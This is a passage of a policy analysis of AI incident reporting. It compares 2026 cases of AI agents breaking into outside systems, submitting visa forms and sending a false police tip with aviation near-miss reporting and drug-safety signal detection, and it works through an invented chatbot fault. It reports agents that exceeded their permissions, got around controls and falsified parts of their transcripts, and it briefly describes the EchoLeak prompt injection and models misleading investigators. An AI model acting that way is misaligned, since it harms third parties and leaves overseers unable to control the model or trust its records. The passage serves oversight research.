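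OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A 15-day deadline would have roughly halved that delay, and a 72-hour deadline would have cut it by about nine tenths.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

Hugging Face had the most obvious reason to sue but is not known to have done so. It worked with OpenAI on the repairs, and OpenAI gave it access to a program for companies that use OpenAI's models to defend computer systems. The four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco around November 12, and California sued OpenAI there on November 16.

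Criminal law was of little use because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main federal hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. California relies instead on its unfair business practices law and on public nuisance law. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and wants a court order, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

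The most important new allegation in California's complaint is that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number OpenAI had publicly disclosed at 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about at most a third of them.

The state got that number from its investigative subpoenas, not from discovery. California had announced an investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records a subpoena served more than six weeks before the suit. A reporting body with the same power could have obtained and published the count without suing anyone. The subpoenas produced little else. The state complains that OpenAI sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages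 describing some of the incidents.

OpenAI disputes this picture. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation and the company's notices to affected organizations. They also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That objection may not help much as a legal defense, but it supports the view that the fault is not unique to OpenAI.

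By early December the case was less than three weeks old, with no known ruling or discovery. On November 22, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If the suit survives, discovery could show what the team that noticed the agents in May told its managers, and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face made contact first.

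Other states have asked for information without suing. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states. It describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released" in July, although OpenAI says it never meant to release the main model. In Europe at least, the duty to report may depend on whether the model counts as released.

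In September, California officials held that the attack was too minor to require a report under the state's AI safety law. In November, the state's attorney general sued over the same attack, alleging that it endangered the public. Both positions can be legally correct because the laws differ, but a company could have fully complied with the safety law without telling the state about an attack that the state later sued over.

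### Proposals for lower thresholds and independent investigations

GovAI responded to the break-ins with seven recommendations. It recommended extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that happen while a company is training, testing or using a model internally. Together, these two changes would have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May. GovAI also recommended piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

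GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something, which Hugging Face could not do on July 16, and a legal requirement specifying which data developers must keep. This is harder than ordinary record-keeping. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, and a small share of their activity was missing from the data that Wijk and colleagues received.

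GovAI would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigation at OpenAI was voluntary and narrow. It covered the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and July 13, but not the earlier incidents in training or the quality of OpenAI's response. The researchers spent six days on the company's premises and faced so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

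OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this because they wouldn't need an invitation.

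GovAI's last recommendation is to require developers to plan repairs, and to have someone check that they carry them out and share the lessons with other companies. According to The Decoder, METR has called for a similar process, in which companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth to find out what drove the agents and how training produced it.

Wider duties could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. NHTSA's first reader had about 44 seconds for each complaint, and a law that covered every near miss could leave an AI agency with similarly little time for each report. If the nonprofits are right that companies were examining thousands of events, a few specialists could not study each one.

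The cost of the Hugging Face investigation gives a rough idea of the problem. It used up to 18 person-days on site (three people for six days) and about $400,000 worth of computing. Giving the same treatment to 80 incidents would take

80 × 18 = 1,440 person-days on site,

or more than six years of work for one person, and $32 million in computing. Most of the 80 were presumably much simpler, so this is an upper estimate, but it leaves out all the work done elsewhere and covers only one company.

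The objection is stronger against investigating every event than against collecting a short report on each. One person could carefully read eighty reports from one developer, especially if each gives the model's version, the agent's instructions and its actions. Thousands of reports would need sorting by software first. A threshold based on the agent's behavior, such as entering an outside system without being told to, would be easier to apply than one based on catastrophic risk, because the logs can show whether the behavior occurred.

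A short report can make a serious problem look minor. The July 5 outage would have looked minor on a form, so an office that investigated only the most alarming reports would have missed it. To catch such a case, the office would need to notice that the same agents kept getting around the same controls, much as GM's critics wanted NHTSA to connect stalls with failed airbags.

### The five dates for the agent break-ins

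The companies and Hugging Face made the pattern public before any reporting body or court did. The AI Office acted about two and a half months before the first known lawsuit, but it was responding to events already in the news.

| Date | Agents that break into outside systems |
|---|---|
| First known event | June 2026 for the Medicare portal; OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission on May 26 |
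| Enough reports held | Not established for any outside body; OpenAI held the first signs in late May |
| The body acts | By August 29, 2026, with the AI Office's first requests for information |
| First lawsuit | About November 12, 2026, by four nonprofit groups |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | November 2026, including California's count of more than 80 incidents; the companies' own disclosures had made the pattern public from July |

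## Confidential near-miss reports in aviation, and the plan to copy them for AI

OpenAI staff saw agents leaving notes and going online about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they had no clear duty to tell anyone outside the company. In US aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent warnings of this kind to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, describing in confidence things that went wrong or nearly did. In October 2026, federal agencies began asking AI developers to share near misses too.

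### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport near Washington in a storm. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew discussed how low the clearance allowed them to fly. They descended too early and hit a mountain ridge. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a controller in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain.

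The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no system for passing on such warnings. Accounts differ on whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also knew. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that United shared the incident only internally. *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, reports that United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, says in the article that the FAA didn't know what to do with the information.

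The FAA started its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that another body should receive the reports, because the FAA also punishes pilots who break the rules. The union suggested NASA, which studied human error in flight and had no power over anyone's licence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

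### What a pilot gets for reporting

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the bargain. The FAA will not ask NASA for a report or use one to penalize anybody. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime, no aircraft accident and no lack of competence;
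- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

Reports about crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

For all other reports, NASA removes the names in stages. The top of each form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details and destroys the original report. It also removes airport names, replacing many with "ZZZ". According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

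The FAA's promise covers its own penalties, not lawsuits by injured passengers. But a passenger's lawyer couldn't get a pilot's original report from NASA, because it would no longer exist.

### Two million reports

By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports. It received 106,087 that year, or 408 per working day, more than the about 330 complaints a day that one NHTSA employee had to read in 2014. AOPA put the ASRS staff at 28 people, many with long experience in aviation.

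One hazard they identified was a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors reflected blinding light into cockpits. The FAA had approved the mirrors. After pilots reported the glare, ASRS issued an alert, and the warnings also reached the California Energy Commission. The plant eventually repositioned the mirrors without a crash or lawsuit happening first, and complaints declined.

NASA sends alerts about hazards to whoever can act on them, but it can't order anyone to fix a hazard and doesn't issue formal recommendations. Between 2014 and 2023 it sent 1,556 alerts, about one for every 600 reports. The largest group, 389, concerned the condition of airports, and 295 concerned aircraft systems. Many of the problems are simple to correct once the right office hears about them. In 2023, for example, the FAA found that one of its charts showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction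 and promised to correct it by October 5.

### What confidentiality costs

ASRS reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but they can't measure how common it is. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset, which they are not. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying had not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

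The reports also come only from people who choose to file them. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file, because doing so may save their licence. AOPA notes that about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, so more than half do. Mistakes that pilots never notice, or that carry no penalty, are probably underrepresented. Outsiders see an even narrower selection, since only about 7% of reports enter the public database.

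Once NASA has returned the identification strip, its analysts can't contact the reporter again, even if a pattern appears later. If a third report in June made two from January look important, the analysts couldn't ask the January pilots which software their planes were running.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on October 29, 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the second crash, journalists searched the ASRS database and found complaints about the MAX that American pilots had filed between the two crashes.

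In November 2018, two pilots reported that the nose dropped soon after they switched on the autopilot. MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off, so these reports, which looked like a warning the authorities had ignored, were probably about a different problem. Another captain complained that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" because Boeing had left MCAS out of it. That complaint was justified, but the FAA already knew about the problem. On November 7, in response to the first crash, it had ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the manual.

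The ASRS reports are not known to have led to any action on the MAX. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, 2019, citing evidence from the second crash site and satellite data. The reports are therefore weak evidence that the FAA already had the explanation in its files, but fair evidence that pilots' complaints about the manual did not change its view of the plane.

A much better warning never reached ASRS. On the evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft, had the same fault and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written defect report left out important details, including that they had cut power to the automatic system that was moving the tail. The next crew took off the next morning without that information. As in 1974, one crew had survived the hazard that killed another. NASA's analysts take up to five working days to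 screen a report, so even a complete report to ASRS would have come too late.

### What US agencies now ask of AI developers

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 covers both control incidents and near misses, which it defines as events that did not become control incidents but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. In the case of Anthropic's visa applications, the model's submission of the real State Department form was a control incident, but it would have been a near miss if a network filter had blocked it.

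Under the guidance, a control incident doesn't need to affect anyone outside the company, so the notes that OpenAI's agents left on an internal server in May would probably count. But NSA (2026), announcing the guidance four days later, described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A company that followed the press release might leave out the kind of early event that the guidance covers.

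According to Hoefer, developers should preserve records, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write an after-action report. The guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also asks companies to set up their own channels for hearing from outsiders, such as the Philadelphia police, who criticized Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the false tip.

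These practices are voluntary, and some are unfinished. The guidance leaves a shared method for scoring incident severity to future work, and in November NIST still listed evidence collection and information sharing as areas to develop.

The White House has taken a firmer tone. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8 and published a report on its models' unintended actions the next day. The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios report. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. About a week later, the task force put a senior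 defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

The task force's reports and ASRS's serve different purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments. The task force has demanded formal notices, but much of ASRS's value comes from sharing, because NASA sends what it learns back to airports, airlines and pilots. AOPA credits ASRS reports with helping to change the wording controllers use for approach clearances, which had caused the confusion before the TWA crash.

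### Should a candid report be usable in court?

Suppose the Philadelphia police had arrested someone because of the false tip. An honest after-action report on why Anthropic missed the tip for two months would help that person sue the company. Anthropic's lawyers might therefore advise the engineers to leave out their opinions about what went wrong, which is the part other developers most need.

The legal protection that GovAI wants to pilot, known as a safe harbor, could deprive victims of evidence. They would lose more if it covered the records behind a report as well as the report itself. Under that broader protection, GM could have reported its 2012 measurements of weak ignition switches to NHTSA and then withheld them from the families who sued.

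If the law protected only the report, a plaintiff could still demand the logs through discovery. But few people with a claim over a false tip could afford to analyze agents' logs as thoroughly as the Hugging Face investigators did. One compromise is to let courts see the factual account of what the agent did but not the company's opinions about fault. American law treats air crash investigations in roughly this way. Civil courts can admit the factual findings of National Transportation Safety Board investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause.

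A safe harbor also works only if companies face a penalty it can protect them from. The FAA's offer is attractive to pilots because the agency can take away their licences. For AI companies, the federal guidance is voluntary, the task force has announced no penalties, and the state laws covered few of the 2026 break-ins. For most incidents, then, a government could mainly offer an AI company protection from lawsuits, which would make it harder for people harmed by its models to sue.

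The FAA's conditions would also be hard to transfer. Protecting only accidental violations would be too loose for AI, because almost everything an agent does without instructions is accidental from the company's point of view, including events that better security would have prevented. Requiring five years without a violation would be too strict. A careful pilot can meet that condition, but a developer running millions of tasks would probably lose its protection after the first finding against it and then have little reason to report anything else. A better rule might protect a company's first report of a particular fault but not later incidents that it could have prevented once it knew about the fault. This rule would cover a prompt report of the single visa application in May, but not the 19 in August if the company had already known about the first.

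### When the reporter is a company and the actor is a model

A pilot who reports a near miss witnessed it, usually knows what happened, and can decide alone whether to report it to NASA. In an AI company, one engineer may notice an incident while managers and lawyers decide whether to report it. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

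Aviation has a partial answer in programs at individual companies. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these at 262 operators, for pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and others. Some of the programs forward their reports to NASA. An AI developer could run a similar program for its engineers and send copies of their reports to an outside body. The OpenAI team that noticed its agents' behavior in late May could then have sent a warning without waiting for the company to decide that the behavior was an incident. But those engineers would be difficult to keep anonymous, because only a few people work on any one training run.

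Removing the company's identity would cause a different problem. NASA can delete a pilot's name and still report that a mirror is blinding people. With AI, the model's name and version connect one incident to another. If an analyst had 30 reports of agents leaving their test environments and couldn't tell that 24 involved the same model, they would miss the main finding. The reporting body could replace each name with a code, such as "Model 7", and keep the key. But there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which one a detailed report described.

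A pilot can explain on the telephone why he or she descended. A model can also produce an explanation, but it is less reliable. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent this. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The federal guidance advises against relying on AI monitors alone and recommends independent outside auditors. Critics quoted by cybersecurity reporters want companies to use established security firms, not just a few small research groups such as METR.

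Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may never see the incident. Someone else would have to report it, perhaps the business that deployed the agent or the person whose computer the agent entered. ASRS accepts reports from anybody who sees a hazard, and that would be easier to copy for AI than its promise of immunity.

### The five dates for the 737 MAX and the visa applications

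Neither pattern became public through a reporting body. A crash investigation revealed the fault in the 737 MAX, and Anthropic disclosed the visa applications itself.

| Date | Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS | Claude and the visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| First known event | October 28, 2018, on the Lion Air flight that landed safely | May 2026 |
| Enough reports held | Not established for ASRS; the two reports of a dropping nose probably concerned another problem | By August 2026 the State Department held all 20 applications, but it is not known to have linked them to an AI model |
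| The body acts | FAA emergency order on November 7, 2018, prompted by the first crash | October 9, 2026, with the task force's demand for disclosure |
| First lawsuit | November 2018, by a Lion Air victim's family | None known |
| Pattern public through a lawsuit | Investigators, Boeing and the FAA had already made the fault public | None known |

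## One invented model fault, followed through every channel

In the real cases, nobody knows how many failures occurred, so nobody can say how many the reporting body missed. An invented fault avoids this problem. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot for every user, and the new version begins to encourage harmful plans in long conversations, such as a user's plan to stop a medication. The developer intended it to discourage such plans. All the figures for this fault are made up, although a few can be compared with real ones.

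### From 1,000 events to one usable report a fortnight

The chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and each week the fault affects one in 100,000 of them. Users or their relatives recognise 10% of these events as failures and report 5% of those.

| Stage | Number per week |
|---|---|
| The fault occurs | 1,000 |
| Someone recognises it | 100 |
| Someone reports it | 5 |
| The report names the model version | 2.5 |
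| Each of five categories receives | 0.5 |

Half the reports omit the model version, so an analyst can't link them to the update. Clerks file the rest in equal numbers under five categories, including "medical advice" and "emotional harm", much as GM's ignition complaints ended up under steering and engine cooling.

A common alarm rule for drugs requires at least three reports. If all five weekly reports were complete and went into one category, the third would arrive after 3/5 = 0.6 weeks on average, or about four days. With the losses, a category takes an average of 3/0.5 = 6 weeks to collect three reports. By then, the fault has caused 6,000 events. The first of the five categories to reach three reports would take about 2.6 weeks on average, but any given category has a one in ten chance of taking more than 10.6 weeks.

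### Which loss matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Weeks until a category has three reports |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Every report names the version | 3 |
| All reports go into one category | 1.2 |
| People recognise 50% of events | 1.2 |
| People report 50% of the events they recognise | 0.6 |
| People recognise 1% of events | 60 |
| The fault affects one user in a million | 60 |

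The losses multiply, so the most important one is the one that can change the most. Recording complete version numbers can at best halve the delay, and using a single category can cut it to a fifth. If people reported every failure they recognised, the delay would fall to a twentieth. But a reporting body can redesign its form much more easily than it can persuade millions of people to fill it in.

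The assumed rate of five reports a week is probably too high. It equals 260 reports a year about this fault alone, or one for every 385,000 users. The FTC received about one complaint a year, on any subject, for every 730,000 American users of ChatGPT. At that rate, 100 million users would send 2.6 complaints a week. If one in ten concerned this fault, collecting three usable reports in one category would take more than two years. It would take about 11 weeks if no reports were lost to missing versions or split categories.

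### The same fault in court

Suppose that 1% of the events end in death or serious injury, and that 2% of the victims or their families sue. That makes 0.2 lawsuits a week, or one every five weeks. Suppose also that each plaintiff files 26 weeks after the event, which is between the four and a half months the Raines took and the eight months Sewell Setzer's mother took after his death.

The first complaint then arrives after 5 + 26 = 31 weeks on average, and the third after 41. Most of that time is the 26-week delay before filing, so even if all ten people injured each week sued, the first complaint would not arrive until about week 26.

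With the original numbers, the reporting body has three reports in one category about 25 weeks before the first lawsuit. At the FTC's complaint rate, it would be more than a year behind the lawsuit, but it would still come first if its reports were complete and in one category. The design of the reporting form could therefore determine which channel reveals the fault first.

Three reports are also weaker evidence than one lawsuit with a full chat log.

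### The same fault in the developer's logs

The developer has a record of every event, but must find 1,000 of them among 2 billion conversations, assuming each user has 20 a week. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 0.005 events on average, so reading conversations at random is not a practical way to find them.

Suppose instead that the developer uses software that flags 80% of the real events and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other conversations. Searching only long conversations, which make up 1% of the total, makes a large difference:

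| | All conversations | Long conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Real events flagged per week | 800 | 800 |
| False alarms per week | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged conversations a person must read to find three real events | about 750 | about 10 |
| Extra alarms per day after the update | 114 | 114 |
| Normal random variation per day | about 170 | about 17 |

In the narrower search, daily alarms rise by nearly seven times their normal variation, so the developer could notice the fault in a day. In the wider search, the same rise would be too small to notice among the false alarms. To run the narrower search, the developer would have to already suspect long conversations, or routinely compare conversations of different lengths.

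In practice, automated monitoring misses many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors raised the rest, and 11.0% of their alarms about generative AI services were false, compared with 3.8% for other services. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service, and nearly half the AI services were still in development or preview.

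These figures come from one company, are almost three years old, and are mostly about reliability. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 85.5% were slow or failing services or failed deployments, and 14.5% involved bad output or faulty content filters. Users were often the ones who reported bad output, so people may raise a larger share of misbehavior incidents than of outages, though the study doesn't give that figure. The data also leave out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

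Developers now check conversations in several layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters screen conversations as they happen, slower software re-examines the ones the filters flag, and periodic reviews search the logs. Even so, Sidhu and colleagues write, providers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, and would then depend on reports from those affected.

### A flood of complaints about another product

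A central body can lose a pattern even when it has enough reports. One way is masking, in which a flood of reports about other products raises the background against which analysts compare each product. Suppose that after 20 weeks the body holds ten usable reports of the fault in one category, and that a lawsuit against a rival then prompts 1,000 people to report similar behavior by the rival's chatbot:

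| | Updated chatbot | All other chatbots | Proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 10 of 1,000 reports (1%) | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%) | 5.0 |
| After the flood | 10 of 1,000 reports (1%) | 1,040 of 21,000 (5%) | 0.2 |

The updated chatbot is as dangerous as before, but it now looks safer than average. An analyst who excluded the rival's reports would again get a ratio of 5.

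*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in the World Health Organization's database. Reports linked the antidepressant venlafaxine to severe muscle breakdown, but cholesterol drugs called statins cause the same problem and accounted for a large share of the muscle breakdown reports, which raised the number expected for venlafaxine. In 2003 the database held 15 such reports for venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected. With the statin reports removed, 14 remained and only six were expected. The statin reports therefore masked the signal until 2010.

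Lawyers' reports can also cause masking. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, studied reports of bone death in the FDA's drug database. Lawyers sent at least 84.5% of the 7,027 cases that named the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil. Removing the drugs that dominated the reports raised the ratios for the remaining drugs about 2.35-fold.

Such strong effects may be unusual. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, tested almost 50,000 pairs of a drug and a harm. In the EU's database, another product masked about 60% of the pairs to some degree, but the effect was important in only 0.003%, mainly for harms that people rarely report. Removing the worst masking products still revealed 974 signals, some of them real. People would rarely report a new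 kind of chatbot failure at first, so it would be among the harms most at risk of being masked.

### A fault that vanishes in the total

A fault can also disappear when analysts combine groups that behave differently. Suppose that the developer still supplies older models to other businesses, and that the reporting body files every complaint under the developer's name:

| | Reports of the fault | All reports | Share | Ratio to other developers' chatbots |
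|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 5.0 |
| Older models | 10 | 9,000 | 0.11% | 0.6 |
| All the developer's models | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Other developers' chatbots | 40 | 20,000 | 0.2% | |

The older models are better than average, so they cancel out the new model's fault in the combined ratio. If they had been average, the ratio would have been 1.4, still too low to trigger an alarm.

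Combined reports can also hide a problem that mainly affects one group of users. In an example from Fusaroli and colleagues, the antibiotic ceftriaxone had 297 reports of hepatitis, fewer than the 350 expected. Among patients over 85, it had 31 reports, when 13 were expected. The drug's label now lists hepatitis. If a chatbot's fault mainly affected teenagers, adults' complaints could similarly hide it.

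Analyzing groups of reports separately can reveal more signals. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023), a study of US drug reports from 2015 to 2017, found 34.5% more signals when it divided the reports by age and 15.5% more when it divided them by sex. Both divisions made the signals more accurate. Dividing the reports by seriousness lost 13.8% of the signals. European research summarized in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* favored analyzing ages and countries separately over adjusting for them statistically.

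However, smaller groups contain fewer reports, and testing more groups produces more false alarms by chance. A narrower comparison can also worsen masking. If analysts compared the updated chatbot only with companion chatbots, which may attract many complaints about emotional harm, its fault might look normal.

Merging categories has a similar trade-off. Fusaroli and colleagues found three reports of "respiratory tract infection" for a leukemia treatment, against two expected. When they added related terms such as pneumonia, the count rose to 109, against 83 expected, and a signal appeared. But for the psoriasis drug efalizumab, a broad category of nerve disorders hid an excess that appeared only under narrower terms. Merging all five chatbot categories into "harmful advice" would speed up counting but might hide the fault among complaints about bad recipes.

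### Duplicate reports and missing conversations

If a user, his mother and his doctor all report the same conversation, the body receives three reports of one event. The FDA's drug database gives some idea of how common such repetition is. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million of its 24.8 million rows as duplicates. Their method relied on case numbers, so it missed cases reported through several channels under different numbers. When they later matched 12,392 records on drug, dates, sex and country, 1,215 more looked like repeats.

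Reports can also be linked without being copies. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, when 101 were expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of the 886 listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and pain, and concluded that these reports plausibly came from one court case. The excess disappeared without these reports.

Duplicate reports are harder to identify with chatbots because a model may write nearly the same sentences to different people. Software that deleted similar reports could delete reports from separate victims of one fault, which are the ones an analyst needs. If each conversation had a unique number that was included in reports, an analyst could tell whether two reports described the same conversation.

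If the form has no room for the conversation, the analyst also loses the best evidence of what went wrong. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, software bugs and misuse as possible causes of unexpected output. A complaint that the chatbot "gave dangerous advice" could describe the result of any of these, or of a change in training.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. According to the paper, the public information was not enough to tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the logs, including the model's written reasoning, to distinguish these faults, though that reasoning doesn't always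 reflect how the model reached its answer.

A few detailed reports can be better evidence than a high ratio of actual to expected reports. The asthma drug montelukast never had more reports of sensitivity to sunlight than expected. In 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's database, still identified a signal from 16 cases in eight countries. In four cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient restarted it.

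### What would restore the information

The app could add the version to every report automatically. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and system version so that investigators can group incidents with the same source. In the invented case, this change alone would halve the wait.

Language models could then search the free text of every report for descriptions of the same behavior, regardless of the category a clerk had chosen. With complete versions as well, the wait would fall to four days. The descriptions may not need to be long, since length made little difference when Russo and colleagues matched news reports to known incidents, although that task is easier.

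Usage figures would protect against masking. If the updated chatbot has 100 million weekly users, ten reports in 20 weeks is one report per 200 million user-weeks. Complaints about a rival cannot change that rate, although publicity about the updated chatbot could. The body could compare the rate with the one before the update.

None of these measures would help people recognise more failures. The body needs the developer's logs for that, and reports can help the developer find the relevant ones. Ezell and colleagues point out that users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the full record. If reports to an outside body included the same ID, five reports a week could show the developer which kind of conversation to search for. Public databases combine cases from many companies but lack logs, while each developer has only its own logs. A government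 could require companies to supply both cases and logs.

The body would have to request the conversations quickly. Ezell and colleagues say Anthropic stores conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they break its usage rules. In the invented case, the first report in a category arrives on average 28 days before the third. Under a 30-day limit, the first conversation might be gone by the time three reports triggered an alarm, and a plaintiff who sued after 26 weeks would need their own copy. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping any logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do risky work.

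### The privacy objection

People who tell a chatbot about harmful plans may be disclosing things they would not tell a friend. Searching those conversations could expose these users, and those who knew about the search might stop confiding or move to a service with no safeguards. Privacy laws and confidentiality agreements also limit what developers may keep and share. Removing names may not protect users, because researchers have studied ways to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

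Users lose more privacy when the developer searches more widely. In the invented case, staff would have to read about 750 conversations in the wide search to confirm three real events, but only about ten in the narrow search. Good reports could therefore protect privacy by helping the developer narrow the search.

The developer could also run the search itself and send the reporting body only weekly counts for each version, so that no conversation left the company. The body would have to trust those counts unless it had permission to check them by reading a sample of the conversations, which would mean another stranger reading what those people wrote.
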